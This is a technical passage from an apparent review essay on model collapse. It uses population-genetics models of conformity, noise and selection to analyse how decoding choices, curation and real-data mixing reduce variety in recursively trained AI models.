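No single temperature reproduces a majority vote, because the equivalent exponent depends on how evenly the answers are split. With three samples, the exponent is 1.5 near an even split and 1.67 for the 5% answer, and it approaches 2 as the minority becomes very rare. *Conformity in mate choice* criticises Boyd and Richerson's formula because it cannot describe learners who respond sharply to a slight majority. The formula has this limit because its learners observe only three people. With nine samples, the exponent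 near an even split is about 2.5.

Majority voting favors the more common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over three samples raises its accuracy to 64.8%. If it starts at 40%, the vote lowers its accuracy to 35.2%, and further rounds push it toward zero.

### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, all three samples may differ. If developers then choose one of the three at random, the new frequencies follow the formula by Denton and colleagues with *D* = 1. (Their own model keeps *D* just below 1, so that a variant seen once in three always has some chance.)

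For the original mix of 60% piano, 35% guitar and 5% oboe, this gives 66.9%, 30.3% and 2.8%. With only one alternative to the oboe, the oboe's share would be 0.7%. It is higher here because about 6.3% of samples contain one of each instrument, and the random choice selects the oboe in a third of those. If the developers instead discard questions with no majority, the oboe's share falls to 0.8%. The handling of these questions, which a methods section might omit, therefore changes the oboe's remaining share more than threefold.

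Denton and colleagues prove that with three observed individuals and any positive *D*, the variant that starts out most common goes to fixation. The formula itself shows why. Write *S* for the sum of squared frequencies. One generation multiplies the ratio between variants *i* and *j* by

(1 + *D*(*p*ᵢ − *S*)) / (1 + *D*(*p*ⱼ − *S*)),

and this factor is above 1 whenever *i* is the more common of the two. The leader therefore pulls away from every rival. If several variants tie for first place, they end with equal shares and all the others vanish. The result also holds for larger numbers of observed individuals, provided that learners conform whatever mixture they happen to see. The power rule has the same outcome, since it multiplies every log-odds by θ.

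In the earlier example, the oboe starts at 5% against 95 rivals at 1% each. It is the most common answer, so with θ = 2 its share grows to 21%, 87% and 99.98% over three generations. Against a single rival at 95%, its share would fall to 0.3% in the first generation. A researcher who grouped the 95 rivals as "other" would therefore wrongly predict the oboe's decline. Denton and colleagues warn of a related problem when a new variant enters a population split almost evenly between two old ones. A model with only "new" and "not new" correctly predicts that the new variant disappears, but cannot show which old variant takes over.

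The simple result can fail when learners conform to some mixtures and anti-conform to others. With three variants, this requires learners to observe at least four individuals. In one of the paper's cases, when two of the four hold one variant and the other two hold one each of the remaining variants, learners adopt the most common variant 72.5% of the time instead of 50%. When three of the four hold the same variant, learners adopt it 67.5% of the time instead of 75%. The population then settles with two variants at 50% each and the third gone, even if all three started at different frequencies. Animals can show this mixed behaviour: the paper cites an experiment in which female fruit flies copied a 60% majority more often than its share, but an 83% majority less often than its share. A text curator who favoured popular answers but thinned out near-duplicates would also follow a mixed rule.

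Under pure anti-conformity, the paper finds endless cycles and even chaos when each learner observes 15 others and strongly prefers rare variants. This happens because learners can make a rare variant common in one step and then avoid it in the next. High temperature cannot cause cycles or chaos because it shrinks the log-odds without changing their sign, so frequencies move steadily towards equality.

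### Top-k, top-p and beam search

Developers rarely rely on temperature alone. They also cut off the least likely tokens because, as Aboulalaâ explains, if a model gives 3% of its probability to implausible tokens, a 500-token text will almost certainly include at least one, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake. *Top-k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

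Truncation combines two extremes of the conformity scale. A token below the cut-off drops to zero probability at once, as if the exponent were infinite. The remaining tokens have an exponent of 1, since rescaling leaves their ratios unchanged. In the three-instrument example, a top-p threshold of 0.9 removes the oboe and raises the guitar from 35% to 36.8%, whereas a low temperature would have reduced the guitar's share too.

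When the step is repeated, top-k removes tokens only in the first generation, because only *k* remain afterwards. Top-p can keep removing them, because each generation rescales the surviving probabilities to add up to 1, and the next may then remove up to another tenth of the total probability. From 1,000 equally likely tokens, it would leave 900, then 810, then 729. The process stops only when every surviving token has a share above 10%, since dropping any of them would then leave less than 0.9. At most nine tokens can therefore survive in any given context.

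Temperature and truncation reinforce each other. At *T* = 0.9 alone, the guitar would still have an 8.7% share after 14 generations. Adding a top-p threshold of 0.9 after the temperature step removes the oboe in the first generation and the guitar in the fourteenth, when its share first drops below 10%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperature, small *k* and *p*, and few candidates as ways to prune the tail from the next training set.

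Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit of temperature sampling as *T* approaches zero. Beam search looks for the most likely complete answer, so it approximates the whole-answer rule with an unlimited exponent. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step and extends each one. In the example with "the piano", greedy decoding starts with "a" and so never produces "the piano". A beam search that keeps two partial answers compares all three complete answers and returns "the piano" every time. The language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, so it is near the unlimited-exponent end of this scale.

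The next table shows each rule applied to the three instruments, treating each name as a single token. When all three samples differ, the vote picks one of them at random.

| Rule | Piano after 1 generation | Guitar after 1 | Oboe after 1 | Guitar after 5 | Oboe after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, or one vote | 60% | 35% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 62.0% | 34.1% | 3.9% | 28.3% | 1.1% |
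| Top-p at 0.9, or top-k with *k* = 2 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 66.9% | 30.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 74.2% | 25.3% | 0.5% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Greedy decoding, or unlimited votes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

How the rules rank from gentlest to harshest depends on the answer. For example, top-p is the gentlest selective rule for the guitar but among the harshest for the oboe.

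Even greedy decoding can leave some variety, because tokens compete only with others in the same context. Riis works out which mixtures of texts survive it when the learner counts word sequences and the corpus consists of many separately started texts. If each word depends only on the one before, texts that repeat AAAA and BCBC can coexist in any proportion, because no word has different continuations in the two. AAAA and ABAB cannot coexist, because A is followed by A in one and by B in the other. A rare text can therefore survive even the strongest majority selection if no common text continues the same contexts differently.

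### Selection by an outside standard

Many training loops select outputs by a standard other than how common they are. A program may have to pass its tests, or a user may pick the best of several images. Such selection can also remove variety, but it is not conformist, because a rare output becomes more common if it meets the standard. Researchers in cultural evolution similarly distinguish conformity from payoff bias, the tendency to copy whatever brings the highest return.

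In an early result on such loops, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when people choose the outputs that the next model trains on. Their motivating case is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset collected the enlarged images. In the model, a person sees *K* outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where the reward *r* measures how much people like that output. As *K* grows, one generation approaches

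*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ *e*^*r*ᵢ / Σ*p*ⱼ *e*^*r*ⱼ.

Dividing the formula for *i* by the formula for *j* and taking logarithms, as before, gives

log(*p*ᵢ′/*p*ⱼ′) = log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) + (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ).

Curation adds a fixed amount to an output's log-odds each generation, whereas conformity multiplies them. Although its share could only shrink under majority selection, an output that starts at 0.1% and has a reward advantage of 1 over its only rival passes 50% in the seventh generation of curation.

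Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop uses only curated output, the expected value of *e*^*r* rises to the maximum among the first model's outputs, and every output with a lower reward eventually vanishes. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so a rare one among them survives, whereas it would be lost under conformity. The process is slower with a finite *K*, and no output's share can grow more than *K*-fold in one generation. Adding real data in each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution.

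Majority selection is a special case of curation. If the reward is *r*ᵢ = (θ − 1) log *p*ᵢ, then *p*ᵢ*e*^*r*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ^θ, and the curated loop becomes the conformist rule. The curators, whether people or a program, then favour outputs only for being common already. Real curators may favour outputs both for being common and for their quality. Raters who find familiar phrasing easier to read would push a loop towards conformity even while they tried to judge quality.

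A loop can also combine the two by generating at a low temperature and then curating. If the better of two answers has a reward advantage of Δ, its log-odds *L* change according to

*L*′ = θ*L* + Δ.

The two forces balance at *L* = −Δ/(θ − 1). The better answer takes over if it starts above that point and disappears if it starts below. At a temperature of 0.9 with Δ = 0.2, the balance point is a share of 14%. A better answer that starts at 20% therefore takes over, but one that starts at 5% falls to 4.4% in the first generation and keeps falling, even though the curators prefer it every time.

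Curation becomes less predictable when models train on one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two such models and shows that giving one of them more curated data can lower that model's expected reward. In the paper's worked example, a caption model and an image model each adjust to the other. The curated captions push the caption model partly in the direction people prefer, but the image model's response reverses that part of the push. The example is flawed evidence about real loops because it calculates the effect at an equilibrium that repeated training would not reach, since feedback between the models multiplies some deviations by about 1.6 each round. The paper also reports experiments in which extra curation fails to help. Neither the paper's theorem nor its example involves a preference for common outputs, so a loss of variety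 in such a system would not by itself indicate conformity.

### Descriptive and normative publication

Riis similarly distinguishes "descriptive" from "normative" publication. Descriptive publication applies no quality standard to text entering the shared corpus, whereas normative publication scores or checks the text first. "Descriptive" means only that authors accept the corpus as it is, not that they over-copy whatever is common.

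Theorem 2 in the paper concerns learners that count sequences of *m* words but publish longer blocks of *m* + *L* words. Under descriptive publication, the corpus stops changing only when it is "shallow", meaning that the frequencies of *m*-word sequences determine the frequencies of all longer ones. For example, in a corpus that repeats AAB, a learner that looks back one word finds that A is followed equally often by A and B, and that B is always followed by A. It therefore loses the rule that B comes after exactly two As, and one in six of the three-word blocks it produces is AAA, which never occurs in the original.

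This loss is a case of learner bias, caused by a learner with too short a memory. It is not conformist, since the frequencies of A, B and every two-word sequence stay the same. The bias is toward smoothing, since the new corpus contains more kinds of three-word block than the old one.

Riis proves that longer structure can survive under normative publication if the standard requires it. Riis measures this by the number of extra bits per block a reader would need to encode the corpus after assuming that the short-memory learner had written it. This number stays above zero and can reach, but not exceed, *L* log₂ *s*, where *s* is the number of words in the vocabulary. For AABAAB it is two thirds of a bit.

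In a calculation with five words, *m* = 3 and *L* = 2, the gap has practically vanished after 40 generations under descriptive publication, but it settles at 2.57 bits out of a possible 4.64 under normative publication. The normative result follows almost directly from the set-up, because 80% of the new text in each generation comes from a fixed target that contains the longer structure.

An outside standard can also favour common text indirectly. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis's filter favours words that let the model keep generating without reaching a two-word context with no recorded continuation. The filtered text becomes more repetitive. Rare phrases are more likely than common ones to lead to such a context, so the filter partly selects for commonness even though its rule does not use frequency.

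## The mathematics of noise and selection together

Real training loops combine mechanisms that theorists usually study one at a time. For example, Seddik and colleagues state that their results describe only sampling error, because every model in their theory is unbiased.

To combine the mechanisms, let *f*(*p*) be the share that an answer with share *p* would have in the next generation if the sample were unlimited. Under unbiased copying *f*(*p*) = *p*. With a single rival answer and a temperature of 0.9, *f*(5%) is 3.7%. If the next model trains on *n* answers, the count follows a binomial distribution with probability *f*(*p*), so

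E[*p*′] = *f*(*p*) and Var(*p*′) = *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))/*n*.

Selection and learner bias determine *f*, and the sample size determines how much the results scatter around it. In the example, selection lowers the 5% answer by 1.3 percentage points in one generation. With 100 answers per generation, the typical random fluctuation is 1.9 points, which could easily hide the fall. The fall and the fluctuation are the same size at about 200 answers, and with 10,000 the fall is seven times larger.

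Four tests follow from these formulas. Each changes something that affects the mechanisms differently.

| Test | Sampling noise | Majority selection | Learner bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the sample | Loss slows in proportion to *n* | Loss barely slows | Loss barely slows, unless the bias shrinks with *n* |
| Run many lineages | Answers win in proportion to their starting shares | The most common answer nearly always wins | The answer that the learner prefers nearly always wins |
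| Average over lineages | Every share stays constant | Minority shares fall | Shares move towards the learner's preference |
| Vary the starting shares | No start moves on average | Each start moves towards its own majority | All starts move towards one point |

The last column does not cover a learner that sharpens, because sharpening has the same effect on frequencies as majority selection.

### Enlarging the sample

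Under noise alone, a 5% answer has an even chance of disappearing within about 1,400 generations if *n* is 10,000, and within about 144,000 if *n* is a million. Under selection at a temperature of 0.9, its expected count falls to one in 11 generations if *n* is 10,000, and in 15 if *n* is a million. The larger sample multiplies the survival time by 100 under noise but adds only four generations under selection, because selection makes the log-odds against the answer grow exponentially.

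Learner bias can complicate this test. Xu and colleagues describe recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size sets the length of each step and the fitting procedure sets its direction. Bias from limited capacity does not depend on *n*, but in their example of a biased learner, the bias and the typical random error are both 1/√*n* per generation, so a larger sample shrinks them by the same factor. After 100 generations, however, the random errors typically total about 10/√*n* and the bias 100/√*n*. An experimenter therefore needs to vary the number of generations as well as the sample size.

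### Running many lineages

A lineage is one complete chain of models. As shown earlier, an answer that starts at 5% of outputs eventually replaces all others in about 5% of lineages under noise alone, and in none under majority selection with large samples.

With small samples the result lies between these extremes, but usually closer to selection than a single generation would suggest. For example, with 100 answers per generation and a temperature of 0.9, an answer that starts at 40% against one rival has a random fluctuation of 4.9 points in the first generation, over four times the 1.1 points it loses to selection. It still wins only about one lineage in six, compared with 40% under noise alone. An answer that starts at 5% wins fewer than one lineage in 10,000. Both win rates come from continuous approximations. Selection pushes in the same direction every generation, so its effect accumulates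 while the random changes partly cancel.

An experimenter can distinguish selection from noise after one generation, before any one answer takes over. The rare answer's average share across lineages stays at 5% under noise and falls to 3.7% under selection. With 100 answers per generation and about two dozen lineages, this difference would be three times its standard error.

This average must count a lineage that has lost the answer as zero. After 15 generations of pure noise, about half the lineages would have lost a 5% answer, and its average share in the rest would be about 10%. Someone who followed only the survivors would see the answer become more common, which can hide selection. Choosing answers because they looked rare in one small sample of the starting model's output can also hide selection. Some of those answers were underrepresented by chance, so their shares would seem to rise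 when the experimenter measured them again.

Training hundreds of lineages of a large language model would be very expensive, but an experimenter could use many different questions within one chain instead. The experimenter could collect thousands of questions to which the starting model gives a minority answer 5% of the time. Noise would raise the frequency of that answer on some questions and lower it on others, leaving the average at 5%. The questions must be reasonably independent, since a general change, such as a greater tendency to choose option A, would shift the frequencies on many questions together.

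### Varying the starting shares

Swapping the starting shares, as described earlier, distinguishes majority selection from learner bias. The smoothing learner in the instrument example turns a share *p* into 0.9*p* + 0.01, which moves every share a tenth of the way towards 10%. The oboe therefore ends at 10% whether it starts at 5% or 60%.

To see several effects at once, an experimenter can plot the log-odds between two competing answers after one generation (*L*′) against the log-odds before it (*L*), with one point for each starting share. If the loop combines a conformity exponent θ with a fixed preference Δ for one answer, the points follow the line *L*′ = θ*L* + Δ. A slope above 1 indicates conformity or sharpening, and a slope below 1 indicates a pull towards a single point. If the slope is exactly 1, a shift of the whole line indicates a fixed preference. Noise scatters the points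 around the line, and larger samples reduce the scatter.

The same graph can separate sharpening by the learner from selection during generation. At temperature 1, the slope measures only the learner's effect. If it is 1.05, lowering the temperature to 0.9 should raise it to 1.05/0.9, or about 1.17.

### Selection that resembles a smaller sample

Population geneticists summarise the strength of noise with the effective population size, *N*ₑ. This is the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population in which chance acts as strongly as in the population under study. Deffner and colleagues apply the concept to culture. For a population of constant size *N*, they use

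*N*ₑ = (*N* − 1)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each individual. In a training loop, the individuals are training examples, and σ² is the variance in how many copies each one leaves in the next training set. Under unbiased copying σ² is about 1, so *N*ₑ is about *N*.

Conformity raises σ², because an example of a common answer leaves more copies than an example of a rare one. Deffner and colleagues simulated 1,000 individuals who first copied without bias and then switched to a conformity exponent of 1.5. *N*ₑ dropped at once, then recovered to about 1,000, because one variant had nearly taken over and individuals no longer differed in their chance of being copied. Weaker conformity left *N*ₑ largely unchanged, although diversity still fell. Strong anti-conformity also lowered *N*ₑ, but it increased diversity.

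This measure can therefore miss strong selection. For the mix of 60% piano, 35% guitar and 5% oboe, a temperature of 0.5 raises σ² only to about 1.10 and lowers *N*ₑ by 9%, yet the oboe's share falls by 90% in that generation.

A researcher who instead estimated the effective size from the fall in heterozygosity would make the opposite mistake and attribute the effect of selection to noise. With unlimited samples, a temperature of 0.9 lowers *H* for the three instruments from 0.515 to 0.498. Noise alone would cause the same average fall if each generation had 30 answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the implied sample is four answers.

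Machine-learning researchers usually know the size of the training set, which gives them an advantage over researchers who study culture. If 10,000 examples lose variety as fast as 30 would, ordinary sampling noise cannot be the reason. Conformity is one possible cause, but another is that the examples were copied from only a few sources. Deffner and colleagues show that if everyone else copies only *R* individuals, the effective size *N*ₑ equals *R*. A training set made by duplicating 30 outputs until there were 10,000 examples would therefore have an effective size of 30, even without any preference for common answers. Generating more distinct outputs would slow the loss caused by duplication but would not stop selection.

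A single small generation can also have a lasting effect. In one example, a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 individuals for one generation, ten generations ago, has an effective size of about 92.

### Keeping all the earlier data

Everything so far assumes that each generation's data replaces the earlier data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens to a bell curve when data accumulate instead. The process starts with *n* real data points. Each generation fits a bell curve to the whole pool, draws *n* new points from that curve and adds them to the pool. The proof has three main steps.

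1. Batch number *t* makes up 1/*t* of the pool, so only 1/*t* of its random error reaches the pooled mean. The batch mean has variance σ²/*n* around the previous pooled mean, so the batch adds σ²/(*nt*²) to the variance of the pooled mean.
2. The curve's own expected variance falls by the same amount. One generation multiplies it by 1 − 1/(*nt*²).
3. Over all generations the factors multiply to (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − 1/(4*n*))(1 − 1/(9*n*)) and so on. The mathematician Leonhard Euler showed that this infinite product equals sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*).

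The expected variance therefore settles at 84% of the original for *n* = 10, at 98% for *n* = 100 and at 99.8% for *n* = 1,000. Under replacement, the variance would go to zero in almost every chain.

Accumulation limits the error because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6, or about 1.64. The expected squared error of the mean therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of a single fit to the real data. Under replacement, each generation adds as much error as the original fit, so the error has doubled after one synthetic generation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result for accumulation to a broad class of statistical models.

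The same product applies to lists of answers. When the learner reproduces the frequencies in the pool, a batch adds *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nt*²) to the variance of an answer's share, so expected heterozygosity also settles at 98% of its original value for *n* = 100. No answer can vanish from the pool, because nothing is deleted. An answer's share can still change considerably in the early generations, and an answer absent from the first real dataset never appears.

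Training on the whole pool takes more compute every generation, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a version in which each model trains on a fixed-size random subset of the pool. Across five kinds of model, the error on real data was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

### Why accumulation does not stop selection

Keeping the old data when new data is added multiplies the change at generation *t* by 1/*t*, whatever its cause. The total variance from random changes stays bounded, because variances add and the sum of 1/*t*² is finite. Changes in a constant direction add up directly, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of *t*. Keeping the old data can therefore limit the damage from noise, but it only slows the effects of selection and learner bias.

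Kazdan and colleagues prove a case of this for learner bias. Their learner smooths the data by replacing each point with a small bump of fixed width *h* and adding the bumps together. Under replacement, smoothing adds *h*² to the variance every generation. Under accumulation, it adds only *h*²/*t* in generation *t*, but the total still grows without limit. They show that the variance stays finite if the bumps narrow fast enough as the pool grows.

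Temperature has a similar effect in the other direction. For a bell curve, generating at temperature *T* multiplies the variance of the new batch by *T*. With unlimited samples and *T* = 0.9, replacement reduces the variance to about 0.003% of its original value after 100 generations. Under accumulation the variance also approaches zero, but it shrinks only roughly as *t*^(−0.1), so 66% remains after 100 generations and 26% after a million.

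Answers follow the same pattern. At a temperature of 0.9, a 5% answer with a single rival falls below 1% in five generations under replacement and in about 180 generations under accumulation. If the developers add only unanimous majority votes, the answer gets no new copies, and its share is 5% divided by the number of batches.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a related result for selection towards a fixed target. Their motivating example is hospitals or banks that filter synthetic data by comparing it with their own small, unrepresentative records. In each generation the model produces candidates, and a filter keeps the fraction α that scores best and adds them to all earlier data. The score rewards closeness to the target **u**\*.

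Their first theorem states that the mean of the fitted curve converges to **u**\* and its variance converges to zero, even though the original data remain in the pool. The second states that the total variance shrinks at least as fast as a constant times *t*^(−ψ), where ψ measures how strongly the filter narrows the distribution. In a simulation with 200 selected samples per generation, variety fell quickly at first under both regimes. It then kept falling slowly under accumulation, as the theorem predicts.

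The theorems assume that the score has a single peak near the target and that the model starts within that region. The result about the rate also requires that the model stay there and that the selected samples lie closer to the current mean than typical samples do, by a fixed margin in every direction. The last condition is restrictive. If the target lay two standard deviations from the current mean, the selected samples' average squared distance from that mean would be about four times the variance, so adding them would initially widen the pool.

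Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators for ten rounds with unrepresentative reference images. They measured recall, which is roughly how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a filter that chose the images closest to the reference average gave a recall of 0.35, compared with 0.48 for random choice. But on two other collections, the filter gave higher recall than random choice. The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim that such filters reduce variety.

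Qiao's filter favours a fixed target, whereas majority selection favours whatever the current model produces most. If the target were the oboe, Qiao's filter would favour oboes even at a share of 5%. Both kinds of selection can make variance fall as a power of *t*, as the temperature calculation shows, so the rate does not identify the mechanism. The end point can identify it, because runs that start within a fixed target's region all end at **u**\*, while under majority selection each run ends at the output that was most common at its start.

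*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* describes a case in which old and real data gave little protection. Its image models used a guidance scale, which works much like temperature, trading variety for closeness to the prompt. Image quality still deteriorated when the researchers accumulated all earlier images. Even with 90% real images in every round, a standard measure of distance from the originals doubled within six rounds. To explain this, the paper models selection that cuts off part of a trait's range each generation. The trait's average then moves steadily in one direction while its variance stabilises. With noise alone, the average would have no consistent direction and the variance would vanish.

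Selection is probably only part of the explanation. The images also became blurred at a guidance scale of 1, which adds no extra emphasis on the prompt, so the learner's own errors must have contributed. The distance measure mixes image quality with variety, so it cannot isolate the loss of rare images.

### How much fresh real data noise requires

Adding new real data every generation is a stronger remedy than keeping old data. Gilestro derives the exact level of variety the loop settles at when each generation trains on *n* samples from the previous model and *m* real ones. The derivation compares two random draws from the new model, which are equivalent to two draws from its training set of *n* + *m* samples.

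- If both draws pick the same entry, they match.
- If they pick two different inherited entries, they differ with probability *H*, the heterozygosity of the previous model.
- If they pick two different real entries, they differ with probability *H*\*, the heterozygosity of the real source.
- If they pick one inherited and one real entry, they also differ with probability *H*\* on average, because real data hold every answer's average share at its true value.

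Setting the new heterozygosity equal to the old one gives

*H*eq = *H*\* *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²).

When *m* is much smaller than *n*, this is close to *H*\* × 2*m*/(2*m* + 1), so the variety retained depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training set. The loop keeps about 67% of the source's variety with one real sample per generation and about 95% with ten, whether the training set has 200 examples or two million. In simulations with 1,000 items and 200 inherited samples per generation, the settled variety matched the formula to within 0.5%.

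This result is about heterozygosity, which depends mostly on common items. Preserving a rare item takes far more real data. An item with probability 1 in 10,000 appears in only 63% of batches of 10,000 real samples, and with ten real samples per generation it would appear about once in 1,000 generations. Gilestro also shows that concentrating the real data on one topic helps preserve that topic's rare items. When he divided the items into ten topics and used all the real data on one, about half of that topic's rare items survived. Spreading the same amount of data over all ten topics preserved 7% of rare items.

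Real data also let one of the diagnostic tests use a single lineage, averaged over many generations, instead of many lineages. Under noise alone, an item that disappears will eventually return, and its share averages out to its true value over enough generations. If the long-run average share of a rare answer stays below its share in the real data, noise is not the cause of the shortfall.

### Why selection makes the share matter

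Gilestro's formula assumes unbiased copying. The corresponding calculation for majority selection is not in his paper, but it is short. Let *r* be the share of real data in each training set and *p*\* the answer's true frequency. With unlimited samples, the answer settles where

*p* = *rp*\* + (1 − *r*)*f*(*p*).

Suppose that *p*\* is 5%, the answer has one rival and 10% of each training set is real. The real data contribute 0.5 percentage points to the answer's share. If the rest comes from unlimited majority votes, *f*(*p*) is zero and the share settles at 0.5%. If the rest is sampled at a temperature of 0.9, the share settles at 1.1%. At that share, the answer makes up about 0.67% of the generated text, and nine tenths of 0.67% plus 0.5 points is 1.1%.

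Only the share *r* appears in this equation. The next table compares noise with selection for four training sets. The noise column uses Gilestro's formula, and the selection columns leave out noise.

| Real samples | Total samples | Real share | Variety kept under noise alone | 5% answer at temperature 0.9 | 5% answer under unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 95% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
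| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 95% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 99.5% | 0.09% | 0.05% |

When the number of real samples stays the same, adding synthetic data does almost no harm under noise, because noise weakens as the training set grows and this offsets the dilution of the real samples. Selection does not weaken as the training set grows, so under selection the rare answer loses most of its remaining share.

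Kazdan and colleagues looked for both effects by fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter language model on different mixtures of real and synthetic text. A measure based on the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in error on real text, and one based on their proportion explained 34%. Each improved the prediction when added to the other. This is consistent with a loop that contains both noise and directed error, but it is weak evidence about the tail, because the experiment covered one round of training rather than a chain and average error depends mostly on common text.

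The contrast also limits an encouraging result by Turgeman and Tirer on accumulation with fresh real data. They show that a fitted bell curve converges to the truth if the real share of each new batch stays above any fixed positive level, even when the learner cannot tell real data from synthetic. If batches are of constant size, the curve still converges when the real share shrinks towards zero as 1/ln *t*, but the share cannot shrink as fast as 1/√*t*. But convergence can be extremely slow. Once more than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error shrinks more slowly than with real data alone. Halving it requires multiplying the total data by 32 when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and by about 10¹⁵ when 99% is.

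Their model does not include selection. With selection, a pool that accumulates data and receives the same mixture every generation settles at the same point as a loop that replaces its data, because the equation for *p* does not change. With 10% real data and a temperature of 0.9, the 5% answer still settles at 1.1%, however long the developers keep collecting. Keeping it at 4% or more would require about 54% of every batch to be real at that temperature, or 80% under unlimited majority voting.

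## Experiments on networks whose true distribution is known

The formulas so far treat the learner's bias as given, but in a real network someone has to measure it. This is difficult with ordinary text and photographs because nobody knows their true distribution. Experimenters therefore build their own source, such as a list of items with fixed probabilities. They can then compare a chain of trained networks with pure resampling from the same source. If the networks generate at temperature 1 and nobody filters their output, any consistent difference comes from the learner.

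### Networks that smooth and a network that sharpens

Gilestro ran four learners through one such loop. One was a table of observed frequencies, which follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly, so it served as a check on the experimental setup. The other three were a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory; a feedforward network, which has no running memory; and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress examples into short codes and to turn random codes into new examples. As described earlier, the recurrent and feedforward networks smoothed and collapsed more slowly than neutral drift predicts, while the autoencoder sharpened and collapsed faster.

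The most severe loss occurred in an experiment on handwritten digits. Gilestro divided the digits into thirty kinds (ten digits, each in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare, and trained an autoencoder to draw them. He then trained a fresh copy on the first network's drawings alone, and continued in this way for fifteen generations. To count the kinds each network still drew, he used a separate classifier that correctly identified 98.5% of real examples. The count fell from thirty to one, and the last drawings all showed the same blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10% of each training set, all thirty kinds survived.

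Chance alone is very unlikely to have caused this. Under neutral drift, if each network trains on *n* images, thirty equally common kinds take almost 2*n* generations on average to fall to one. Fifteen generations would therefore be typical only if *n* were about eight. A mild sharpening bias, however, would be enough. If the most common kind starts out twice as common as any other, a conformity exponent of 1.2 makes it about 43,000 times as common after fifteen generations.

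Whether the network was biased toward whichever kinds were common is less clear. An autoencoder biased toward an average-looking shape would also end with one blurred drawing, even if that shape had started out rare. Swapping the starting shares, as described earlier, would distinguish between these explanations. The classifier may also have missed some kinds because the drawings had become too blurred to recognise.

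The survival of all thirty kinds with 10% real data is also limited evidence. If a tenth of every training set is real, a kind's average share of that set cannot fall below a tenth of its true share, however strong the bias. All thirty kinds could therefore survive while the rare ones lost most of their share. Gilestro notes that his simulation needed only 5% real data to keep 95% of its variety, and he attributes the difference to the autoencoder's sharpening. But that 5% was about ten real samples, and in his formula the variety kept depends on the number of real samples, not their percentage. The simulation also measured variety as heterozygosity, whereas the autoencoder experiment counted the surviving kinds. The difference between the two percentages therefore does not measure how much more real data is needed because of the bias.

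### Describing the bias with one number

Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding a single adjustable number to the Wright–Fisher copying step. For the autoencoder, this number is a temperature. For the two sequence networks, it is a mutation rate μ, which mixes the observed frequencies *x* with a fixed distribution π, the learner's prior:

*p*ᵢ′ = (1 − μ)*x*ᵢ + μπᵢ.

The smoothing learner in the instrument example had μ = 0.1 and a prior spread evenly over ten instruments. Biologists use the same formula for genetic mutation, which can bring back variants lost by chance.

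A smoothing learner in effect adds samples from its prior to every training set. With *n* samples per generation and a mutation rate of μ, it adds about *n*μ. If *n* is 1,000 and μ is 1%, that makes ten, enough to preserve about 95% of the prior's variety. Over many generations, each item's average share approaches its share under the prior, whatever its share in the real data, so the chain loses the information about which items were common and which were rare.

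This would explain why the recurrent network responded only gradually to real data. In the simulation, a few percent of real data restored nearly all the variety, but the recurrent network's distance from the truth kept falling over the whole range of percentages that Gilestro tested. Suppose a share *r* of each training set is real and the samples are unlimited. A smoothing learner then settles at a mixture of the real distribution and its prior, in which the prior has the weight

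μ / (μ + (1 − μ)*r*).

With μ = 0.1, the prior's weight is 69% if 5% of the data is real, 53% if 10% is, and 22% if 40% is. As with majority selection, the outcome depends on the proportion of real data, not the number of real samples.

Matching a curve with one free number is fairly easy, so the match does not prove that the network follows the formula internally. The fitted number is still useful because it gives the direction and size of the bias in the theory's terms.

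### Why a count of surviving items misleads

Under pure resampling, an item that disappears cannot return, so the number of surviving items is a reasonable measure of tail loss. But a smoothing network still assigns probability to items missing from its training data. In Gilestro's recurrent network, the number of surviving rare modes did not even rise consistently as he added real data.

For example, a model might give one item a probability of 99.1% and nine others 0.1% each, when all ten are equally common in reality. All ten have survived, but heterozygosity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.018.

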